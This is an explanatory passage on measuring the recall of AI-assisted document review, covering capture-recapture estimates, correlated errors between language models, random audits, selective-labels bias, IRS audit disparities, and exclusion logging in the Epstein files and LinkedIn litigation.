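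Breaking the last assumption usually makes the estimated total too high. If each reader finds a different copy of one email, the team will count two records and miss an overlap. Irrelevant records on the lists can also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision, so it doubles if half of that other list is irrelevant. People should therefore confirm that every record is relevant before using it in the formula.

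If both readers miss the same kinds of records, the estimated total will be too low. Suppose there are 600 relevant records, and 100 of them are so veiled that neither reader would recognize them. Working independently, the readers find 400 and 300 of the other 500, with 240 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the formula again gives 500, and it would still give 500 if there were 1,000 veiled records.

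Readers can't detect the error from the interval around the estimate either. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-list version on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. When simulated losses affected records independently, the 95% intervals contained the true total about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the three sources couldn't record, the intervals were barely wider and contained the true total only 19% of the time.

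In a live test, the estimate worked when two activity logs were combined with a different kind of source, the state of the system after the agents had finished. With all three sources, the interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 that Theodoro set aside over data problems. With only the two logs, it contained the total in 10 runs. Two language models may work as poorly together for the triage team as those two logs did.

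### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A group of *k* models with an average correlation of φ is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes, or about 2.2 here. The comparable figure for human annotators on this test was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of its answers to those 51 questions may be debatable.

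The correlation also determines how many records two models both miss. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for false claims that two models both accept, and it applies equally to omissions. Suppose two models each miss one in six of the team's 12,000 relevant records.

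| Correlation between errors | Relevant records both miss | Capture-recapture estimate of that number |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 333 | 333 |
| 0.26 | 767 | 174 |
| 0.39 | 983 | 115 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 |

As the models' errors become more alike, they miss more of the same records, but the estimated number of missed records falls. If two models missed exactly the same records, they would agree on every record, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed records.

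Choosing models from different developers seems to help less than the drop in correlation suggests. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Mixing model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more.

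Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

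None of these studies measured omissions in document triage, so the table's middle rows are only illustrations. Still, models made similar mistakes on quite different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* also found that correlations between models' forecasting errors were far above the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters.

The instruction may cause some of the errors that models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged 84 cases that a different kind of model had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the wording of the criterion leads all the models to the same answer, even where the human label differs. If so, a second model should get an instruction that someone else wrote from scratch.

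Running one model several times is an even weaker check. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested the effect of treating correlated repeat judgments as independent. At a correlation of only 0.25, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true error rate about half the time. A second run can find records the first one missed, as it did in the heat review, but the team shouldn't use two runs of the same model in the capture-recapture formula.

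A second model is most useful for finding records, where the team should read every record that either model flags. A majority vote would throw out a record that only one model had flagged. On a set of legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

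Checking every flagged record takes time, so some teams require a few models to agree. *SciLitBench* (2026) combined two groups of model configurations and kept a paper if enough members of either group voted for it. This found every relevant paper in the test with a precision of 27.5% and cut human reading by about 90%. The researchers seem to have chosen the voting rules using the same papers they tested them on, so recall will probably be lower on new ones. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* also reports a combination that had perfect recall but saved only 42% of the work.

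The best second method for finding rare records is one that fails for different reasons than the first. A search for known account numbers doesn't depend on how anyone described a payment. A person reading one official's correspondence in date order may notice a veiled phrase because of what was written the day before.

### Following connections and looking for gaps

Known relevant records often lead to others. If a flagged email mentions an attachment, someone should open the attachment and read the replies and whatever else the same people sent that week. If an invoice carries an account number, the team can search all the records for that number. This kind of search can also find records that the model never received as readable text, because a file name or email header may still be readable when the contents aren't.

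Reading records connected to one already found is probably the quickest way to find omissions. Random reading turns up one omission for every 490 excluded records, or about one every eight hours. If one in ten connected records is relevant, the team finds one every ten minutes. But the team can't estimate the total from these finds, and like follow-up questions to a search agent, they won't lead to a separate scheme with no link to the first.

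Gaps can point to records that no search would return. If a school's invoices run from 1041 to 1060 but 1053 is missing, or a committee that met every month has minutes for only eleven months of the year, the team knows what to look for. A missing number may have an innocent explanation, such as a canceled invoice, so the gap is a reason to ask the agency about it, not evidence of concealment.

An unbroken sequence of record numbers doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Theodoro compared the estimate from incomplete logs with one based on gaps in numbering. The gap method did well when every action had a number and records were lost independently of one another. Its intervals almost never contained the true total when 5% of actions bypassed the numbering, and never did when records disappeared in blocks of 12. A bribe paid in cash without an invoice leaves no gap, and neither do invoices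 missing from the end of the sequence. Numbers that an agency stamps on pages just before release are even less informative, because the agency can withhold a page before stamping the rest.

### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Suppose the four team members have 100 hours left between them for checking, enough to read 6,000 records. They could divide the time like this:

| Check | Hours | Work |
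|---|---:|---|
| Gaps and expected records | 5 | List missing numbers, dates and attachments |
| Seeded records | 10 | Choose and prepare 60, at ten minutes each |
| Connections | 15 | Read 900 records linked to the most important known ones |
| Second search | 20 | Read 1,200 records that only a different method flagged |
| Doubtful records | 25 | Read 1,500 drawn at random from the 30,000 |
| Random audit | 25 | Read 1,500 drawn at random from everything still excluded |

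The gap and seed checks come first because they can expose a broken step, such as a batch of unreadable scans, before anyone spends days reading. The next three checks may show that the instruction needs changing. The random audit has to come last because its result applies only to the final version, but the team should reserve time for it at the start so that the other checks don't use it up.

At the rates in the earlier example, a team would find about 60 omissions in 25 hours with the doubtful records, and two or three in the random audit. How it should divide its hours therefore depends on what it needs. A newsroom looking for a story could cut the random audit to five hours, which is enough to reveal a severe failure, and spend the other 20 on connections and doubtful records. Lawyers who have to defend a recall figure should move hours from the targeted checks to the random audit.

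After three or four hours on each targeted reading check, the team can compare how many omissions each has found per hour and move time to the most productive one. It shouldn't judge the random audit this way. The audit will nearly always find the fewest omissions per hour, but it is the only check that covers places nobody thought to look.

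## Drawing conclusions from records a model selected

After the checks, the team of four has to decide what it can say in print or in court. Suppose one flagged record is an email in which an official asks a contractor to pay a child's school fees. Once the team has confirmed that the email is authentic and read it in context, it can report the request, however many other records the model missed. The team can also report a minimum at any level of recall, so if it has confirmed 450 problem files, it can write "at least 450".

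Totals, comparisons, trends and claims such as "we found no evidence of payments" all depend on recall. A team can read every record correctly and still get these wrong because of selection bias, the error that arises when the records people examine differ systematically from the ones they don't.

### Two agencies with the same number of problem files

Suppose two agencies each have 10,000 files, and 500 of each agency's files show a problem such as a contract awarded without bids. The first agency's files are typed, and the model finds 90% of the problem files. The second agency's files are poor scans, and the model finds 45%. People read everything the model flags and discard the false alarms, which leaves 450 problem files from the first agency and 225 from the second. The first agency looks twice as bad, even though people correctly confirmed a problem in all 675 files.

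Dividing both counts by the overall recall of 67.5% gives 667 and 333, which leaves the ratio at two to one. The team needs a separate correction for each agency, so it reads 500 randomly chosen excluded files from each.

| | First agency (typed) | Second agency (scans) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged files | 600 | 400 |
| Confirmed problem files | 450 | 225 |
| Excluded files | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Problem files in a sample of 500 | 3 | 14 |
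| Each stands for | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Estimated omissions | 56 | 269 |
| Estimated total | 506 | 494 |
| 95% interval for the total | 462 to 614 | 373 to 672 |

The corrected totals are almost equal and close to the true 500, but their intervals are wide. The second agency could have anywhere from about 175 fewer problem files than the first to about 170 more. The team can reject the two-to-one comparison, but it can't say which agency has more problem files.

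Uneven recall can also create a false trend. If an agency switched from paper to email in 2015, and the model finds twice the share of problems in emails that it finds in paper records, misconduct will seem to double that year.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose the team thinks, before searching, that there is an even chance an official took a bribe. Let *d* be the probability that such a bribe left a relevant record in the collection, and *r* the probability that the search flags that record. If the official took the bribe, the search still finds nothing with probability 1 − *dr*. If there was no bribe, it always finds nothing. After an empty search, the probability that the official took a bribe is therefore:

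(1 − *dr*) / (2 − *dr*)

If a bribe would certainly have left a record and recall is 83%, finding no record lowers the probability of a bribe from 50% to about 15%. With a recall of 45%, the probability falls only to about 35%. If a bribe also had only a 50% chance of leaving a record, the probability falls to 44%, so the team has learned very little.

The right value of *r* is the recall for records that would reveal this bribe. People probably worded those records vaguely, so the overall recall is likely to overestimate *r*. An empty search is stronger evidence against a bribe if the bribe would have left several records. With three records and a recall of 45%, the chance of missing all three is about 17% if the misses are independent. Often they won't be independent, because records about one payment tend to share wording and format.

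A newspaper in this position could write that it found no payments to the official in a search that caught an estimated 45% of the relevant scanned files, but it shouldn't write that "the files show no payments".

### The same problem in bail hearings and medicine

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes one form of this difficulty, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person. Anyone testing whether a program could predict this better than judges therefore has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. Similarly, a triage team has people's verdicts only on the records the model flagged.

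The problem persists in work on AI. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that people want to improve.

A team can try to correct for the model's selection by giving extra weight to kinds of record that the model seldom flags. If it flags one in ten of some kind, each flagged record could stand for ten. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such methods assume every case had some chance of selection. This is rarely reasonable, because the cases that experts find easiest to rule out never get a label. If the model never flags a school invoice, the team has no school invoices to weight. A random audit avoids this problem because it gives every excluded record a known chance of selection.

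*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects selective labels to an older problem in medicine, verification bias, and cites a 1983 paper on it by Begg and Greenes. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they rarely learn about cancers the scan missed. As a result, the scan seems to miss fewer cancers than it does.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

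| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Each stands for | Estimated cancers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 1.33 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall (which doctors call sensitivity) of 91%. Begg and Greenes's correction weights each group up to its full size, as the team did with the two agencies. The corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%.

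The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans for biopsy because they had symptoms, the correction will overstate the number of missed cancers. For the same reason, if the team learns of an excluded record through a tip, it can't add that record to its random sample.

The result is also sensitive to single cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%, a difference of one patient out of 500. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because its sample contained no missed cases. They calculate that one missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

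The correction is much more stable when the sample contains more missed records. In a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, the corrected recall was 65%, and changing the count to 25 or 40 would move it only to 68% or 62%. To find an expected 30 omissions at each agency, the team would have to read about 1,050 excluded files from the second agency and 5,600 from the first. This precision matters less for the first agency because its omissions are few compared with its 450 confirmed files.

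Trained researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### How one round affects the next

A team often uses its confirmed records as examples when it writes the next instruction or trains other software. The model described earlier found 9,900 relevant emails but only 100 of 1,000 relevant spreadsheets. If the team draws 50 examples at random from the records it found, it will probably get no spreadsheets or one, even though one in twelve relevant records is a spreadsheet. The new version may get better at finding emails but not spreadsheets, which would make the next set of examples even more lopsided.

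*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this process in software that uses past crime data to decide where police patrol. In its simplest model, an urn contains red and black balls that stand for two neighborhoods. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

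Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give the second neighborhood about 52% of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model, its share instead approaches 100%. Each crime found in a neighborhood makes another visit there more likely, and the officer learns nothing about the neighborhood not visited. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely.

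Simulations were also run using estimated drug use in Oakland, California. In one comparison, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the visits, but the urn model assigned it all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

This simple model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate everywhere. That assumption fails for the two agencies' files, which makes the feedback worse. Suppose the team starts with an equal split of reading time, then divides each later round's time in proportion to the previous round's finds. If an hour on the second agency's scans produces half as many finds as an hour on the first agency's typed files, the second agency's share of the time falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5 and 1/9. By the sixth round it is 3%, even though both agencies have the same number of problem files.

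Feedback in triage will often be milder than this, because a model can reread every record in each round. The risk is greater when the limit is how much people have time to read, or when reporters choose their next questions based on what the last search found.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to incidents found in places that get more attention. If police spend 90% of their days in one area, the system should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, this brought the urn model to about the right split. It also improved the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although they remained noisy.

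More simply, the triage team can choose examples separately for each type of record, so that emails don't crowd out spreadsheets. It should also include records that the model missed and the random audit found, since these may be of a kind that the instruction doesn't cover. A later test then needs a fresh sample.

### What random tax audits revealed

Tax authorities can't examine every return closely either, so the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects returns using rules, statistical models and human judgment. These systems are a useful comparison with language models because the IRS also audits some taxpayers at random.

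Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't use race to select returns or record it, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods. They report a range because this method is imperfect.

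Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low to moderate incomes. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

The audit rates alone can't show whether the IRS audited Black claimants more often because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this either, because they measure underreporting only among the people the IRS chose to audit. Elzayn and colleagues got around this selective labels problem by using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which let them estimate what other ways of choosing returns would have found.

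"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" divides claimants of the earned income tax credit into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, and estimates that the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every group. If the IRS had selected claimants by total underreported tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The disparity came largely from a decision to look for overclaimed credits. The claimants who underreported the most tax often had undeclared business income, and a disproportionate share of them weren't Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules about claiming children.

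Much of the problem was how the IRS defined a relevant record. A model that followed the IRS's definition perfectly would still have produced a disparity. But the gap was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would imply, so the definition doesn't explain all of it. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, gives one possible reason. The IRS's data more often lacked Social Security numbers for Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that they could claim a child. The IRS thinks this probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

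Feedback may have added to the problem. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS judged its selections partly by how few audits ended with no change to the tax owed. If a taxpayer didn't answer the IRS's letters, the audit usually ended with a change and counted as a success. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, GAO warned that it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. A team reviewing records would make a similar mistake if it counted every flagged record nobody had time to open as relevant, then used those records as examples.

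### The IRS's response

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparities in 2023. The agency then cut the number of audits focused on the credit, introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots, one to test a machine learning model for finding returns that claim credits in error and one to look for false business expenses on returns that claim those credits. Fortune (2024) reported that the IRS described its changes as an overhaul and was also examining more returns from wealthy people and large companies.

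TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS still had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS expected the first results from the business-expense pilot that June, and results from the other pilot about a year after it began. Neither pilot's results seem to be public. Auditing fewer credit claimants should narrow the overall gap, but it doesn't change which claimants the IRS selects.

It is therefore unclear whether the disparity among claimants has shrunk. GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open in 2026, although the latest progress it recorded was from January 2025. One recommendation is to calculate a version of the success rate that excludes unanswered audits. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still concentrate on those two groups and that middle-income taxpayers are the least likely to be audited.

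The IRS also lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen's *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (2026). CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year. GAO (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, though most were still in development. An agency short of auditors has a stronger reason to let software choose its cases and to cut the random audits that could show whether the software chooses well.

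### Keeping some reading time for random records

Random audits have critics even when staff are plentiful, because they burden people who have paid what they owe and take time that auditors could spend on more suspicious returns. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether the agency could combine random and targeted audits.

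Their method first predicts the amount of unreported tax on each return, then groups the returns by that prediction. It picks a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be chosen, and then picks a return at random within that group. Every return has some chance of selection. To estimate the average for all taxpayers, the method weights each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection, much as the team weighted its samples from the two agencies.

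The researchers tried this on random audits from 2006 to 2014. Those audits had already revealed the errors on every return, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the right answer. Each method could choose 600 returns a year.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
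| Highest predictions, plus about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Chance of selection rises with risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

The average error measures how far off a method's estimates are when averaged over many runs, and the standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. The new method was almost exactly right on average, but a typical run missed by about 31%. Choosing only the highest predictions gave biased estimates, but a typical run missed by about 19%, counting both the bias and the variation between runs. Anyone who needed a single estimate would therefore often have done better with that method.

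Henderson and colleagues argue that an estimate with no guarantee against bias is unacceptable for many public purposes. They have a good point, because outside a test like this nobody knows how large the bias is, and repeating the process won't average it out. But a team that runs only one review also needs an estimate with a small spread. Reading a separate random sample, as in the audit of the excluded records, is simpler and easier to explain.

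The second row of the table best answers the complaint about wasted time. Choosing about a tenth of the audits at random reduced revenue by roughly 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the average error by more than half. The IRS also uses the random audits to train one of the models that select ordinary audits, so they help with later targeting.

Even a random sample can give a wrong estimate if reviewers miss things in the records. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion to allow for what its examiners miss in random audits. The IRS is also testing AI to choose the sample for these audits. Using AI this way needn't bias the estimate if every return keeps a known chance of selection and the IRS weights the results accordingly.

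Random reading is a less efficient use of time for the triage team than it was in the tax test. The team has time to read 20,000 records. If it used a tenth of that time on excluded records chosen at random, it would read 2,000 of them and find about four omissions. It would also leave 2,000 flagged records unread. About 1,000 of those would be relevant if the team chose which to skip at random, or fewer if it used the model's ranking to skip the least promising.

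A newsroom that needs only one story it can prove may reasonably settle for reading a few hundred random records. A team that plans to publish a total, compare two agencies or write that it found no evidence should set aside time to read more of them before it starts on the flagged records.

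## Recording exclusions and letting others inspect them

If the team reports that it found no payments to a certain official, readers may reasonably ask how it searched. They can't tell from the flagged records alone. They also need to know which records the team excluded, at which step and why. The team has to write this down during the review, because its members are unlikely to remember each decision a month later.

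### What an exclusion log contains

An exclusion log has one row for every record in the collection, including files that never opened. Four rows of the team's log might look like this:

| Record | What happened | Instruction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000417 | Model answered no | Version 3 | School invoice, names no official |
| 000418 | Filter removed it | – | Same words as 000212 |
| 000419 | Text extraction failed | – | Six-page scan |
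| 000420 | Model answered yes, reader rejected it | Version 3 | Lunch invitation |

Each row also needs a date, the exact model version and a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file). The team should save the model's answers too, since the same instruction may produce different answers later and the company may withdraw the model. A search agent like the New York Times's never makes a decision about most records, so the log has to list the searches, the filters and the pages the model read.

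The reasons are useful when the team learns something new. Suppose a source reveals after a month that officials took bribes in the form of school fees. The team can pull up the 6,200 school invoices that the model excluded because they named no official, and check them against a list of officials' children. Without the reasons, it would have to search all 980,000 excluded records again. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so it doesn't prove that a decision was right, but it helps people find groups of records worth rechecking.

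When a decision changes, the team should add a new row to the log and keep the old one. If version 4 of the instruction changes 300 answers from no to yes, an outsider can then see which records changed, and whether the change came before or after a disappointing audit. Along with the log, the team should keep the inventory of the collection, every version of the instruction, and the results of every audit, including the failed ones. Every record in the inventory should have exactly one current outcome, so that the counts for each outcome add up to the total number of records.

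### Six million pages and five tags

The Justice Department kept much better records of its redactions in the Epstein files than of the material it left out. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the release, the Epstein Files Transparency Act of November 2025 gave the department 30 days to publish all its unclassified records relating to Epstein. The department could withhold or redact material on only five grounds, such as victims' privacy. It had to publish a written justification for every redaction and send Congress a list of the categories of records it had released and withheld.

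According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated January 30, the department collected more than six million pages and published nearly 3.5 million. More than 500 lawyers and other staff did the first review. The department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated January 4, required them to give each document one of five tags.

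| Tag | What happened next | Justification the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive (relevant under the Act) | Reviewer checked for redactions | One for each redaction |
| Non-responsive | Reviewer moved on | None |
| Duplicate | Reviewer moved on | None |
| Error | Department did not publish it | None |
| Foreign language | Department did not publish it | None |

Reviewers had to choose the grounds for redacting each document from a menu, but they had no such menu for explaining why a document was non-responsive. The protocol told them to email questions instead of entering them in the review software, and to use the software's free-text notes "sparingly". Any explanation for a doubtful exclusion was therefore likely to be recorded separately from the document.

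Reviewers had little time to write explanations. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ's Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by 'Very Rocky Start'* (2026) reports that one division set a quota of 1,000 pages a day, or 29 seconds a page over an eight-hour day. More than two-thirds of its 232 reviewers missed the quota. But choosing a reason from a menu takes only a second or two, and reviewers already did so for redactions.

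In the commentary *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, Rye (2026) argues that four of the five tags let the department leave out a document without any public accounting, and that most of the unpublished pages were left out this way. The second claim is probably true, but nobody outside the department can tell how many pages got each tag. The department said it had redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages as privileged, which leaves at least 2.3 million unpublished pages without a count for each reason.

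Many of those pages may be harmless copies. The department told Congress that it had deliberately collected too much and that its offices had shared files with each other. A log listing the published copy of each duplicate would let an inspector confirm this quickly.

The tags also mixed different kinds of exclusion. Under a footnote in the protocol, reviewers had to mark victims' school records, immunization records and yearbooks as non-responsive. The department could have withheld these files openly, because the Act already allowed it to do so to protect victims. Rye doesn't see the footnote as evidence of bad faith, and protecting a yearbook is clearly right. But the non-responsive documents now include both irrelevant ones and relevant ones that the department meant to protect, which makes them harder to audit. A sixth tag, "victim's personal record", would have kept the two kinds separate.

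The department's public explanations didn't match either. In its January 30 letter, the department disclosed that it had not published foreign-language pages or files that its software couldn't load. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Publishes 3.5 Million Responsive Pages* (2026), a press release from the same day, listed four categories that supposedly covered everything unpublished, but included neither of these. A report to Congress two weeks later described the "only category" of withheld records as those in which reviewers couldn't separate protected or privileged material from the rest. Perhaps the department didn't think of unread records as withheld, but readers can't see them either way.

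Forty specialist lawyers checked a sample of the first reviewers' work, but the letter gives neither the size of the sample nor the number of errors. Partway through the review, according to the letter, the department decided that certain people it had first treated as victims no longer needed protection. Reviewers stopped redacting those names from then on, and the department conceded that inconsistencies probably remained. If it had recorded the version of the guidance used for each decision, it could have found the documents reviewed under the old guidance and corrected them.

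The Washington Times (2026) reported that members of Congress could ask to see unredacted versions only of documents the public already had. They could check what had been redacted from those documents, but not whether a reviewer had wrongly excluded others.

### Phang v. Blanche

Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who covers the Epstein case, sued Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, on April 27, 2026. In May she asked the court for several immediate orders, including one to make the department start reviewing its foreign-language records and another to make it publish the log of redactions that the Act required. Phang argued that without the log there was "no systematic way" to evaluate the release, and said it had taken weeks to find the gaps.

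The department argued that the Act gave private citizens no right to sue, that Phang had suffered no injury different from the general public's, and that she could use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Judge Emmet Sullivan rejected all three arguments on June 25. He found that Phang could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on challenging agency decisions, and that she had probably been injured because she lacked information the Act made public and she needed for her stories. He also found that FOIA was not an adequate substitute, because an agency would probably refuse to review the foreign-language files as too burdensome and doesn't have to create a log that doesn't exist.

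Sullivan granted the injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The department had not answered Phang's claims that it was breaking the Act, so Sullivan treated them as conceded. The June ruling is therefore a weaker precedent on what the Act requires, because Sullivan heard only one side of that question.

In early July the department defended its redactions (ABC News, *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate*, 2026) and asked for 60 more days (Deese, *DOJ defends withholding more Epstein files, seeks 60-day extension from judge*, 2026). It had told Congress that it wasn't feasible for a first-level reviewer to judge whether a foreign-language document fell under the Act. On September 16, Sullivan rejected that explanation and gave the department until September 24 to report that the review was underway (The Dispute Index,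 *Phang v. Blanche*, 2026, citing court filings). He declined to hold Blanche in contempt because he considered it premature.

The department appealed. On October 1, it asked Sullivan to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing again that Phang couldn't sue and adding that the Act didn't require it to produce foreign-language documents. On October 28, three appeals judges refused to pause the review, because the department hadn't shown that starting it would cause irreparable harm. Their order doesn't require the department to release any record and leaves the main appeal undecided. Phang (2026) wrote on November 3 that the review had begun and that she was seeking weekly progress reports.

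Nobody has published the number of foreign-language pages, so outsiders can't tell whether the review will take days or years. A simple program can identify the language of most readable text, and the department could have published a count by language in January.

Sullivan also ordered the department to submit ten documents without redactions for private inspection. When it complied, the department admitted wrongly blacking out one of Epstein's own email addresses, according to Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026). The January protocol had specifically told reviewers not to redact his email addresses. The error shows that the department's earlier checks had missed a plain violation of its own instructions, but it is weak evidence of the error rate across the release because the ten documents were not a random sample.

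In November, a department declaration named Everlaw, which the Miami Herald also used, as the software for the review. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that Everlaw offers generative AI tools but that it was unclear whether reviewers had used them. In Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026), Michael Popok, a trial lawyer and podcast host, argued that officials "probably" used Everlaw's translation feature and so knew what the foreign-language files contained. He was speculating, since the feature may have gone unused. But if Everlaw can translate in bulk, as Popok described, it is harder to see why a first-level reviewer couldn't at least sort those files.

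The department had until December 1 to produce its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions. By November 27 it had filed one that, by Popok's account, was a page and a half long and consisted mostly of public laws, court filings and a couple of short memos. Popok, who sides with Phang, said it left out nine training videos and messages about flagging documents with President Trump's name. The training materials matter because the written protocol may not fully explain how reviewers learned to use the five tags.

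### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Phang could point to a specific group of unread records because the department had disclosed it. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn Premium subscribers who accuse the company of monopolizing a market, had no such disclosure to rely on. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches, then used aiR, the Relativity tool, to decide which of the remaining documents it had to hand over. People checked samples from each of the tool's categories.

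The plaintiffs asked for the tool's error rate, the number of people checking it, and estimates of elusion, the share of excluded documents that are relevant. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on July 1, 2026. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) gives the two grounds. First, an earlier order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it intended to use such software, and it had done so. Second, courts disfavor "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for evidence about how an opponent searched, unless the party asking can show a "specific deficiency". The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents.

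There are sensible reasons for this rule. A company usually knows its own files best, and a lawsuit could become a long argument about searches. The parties would argue over even a single elusion figure, given that two pairs of Irish barristers tested the same review and got recall figures of 91% and 40%. Some companies might also test less if they had to hand over every bad result.

But the rule requires plaintiffs to show a deficiency without the measurement most likely to reveal it. Suppose aiR rejected 150,000 of the 204,444 documents. At an elusion rate of 0.5%, it would have missed 750 relevant documents, and at 5% it would have missed 7,500. The plaintiffs could receive the same documents in both cases. They can look for missing attachments or unexplained gaps in correspondence, but this will reveal only some of the omissions. LinkedIn was already paying people to check samples, so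 reporting the results would probably have cost little.

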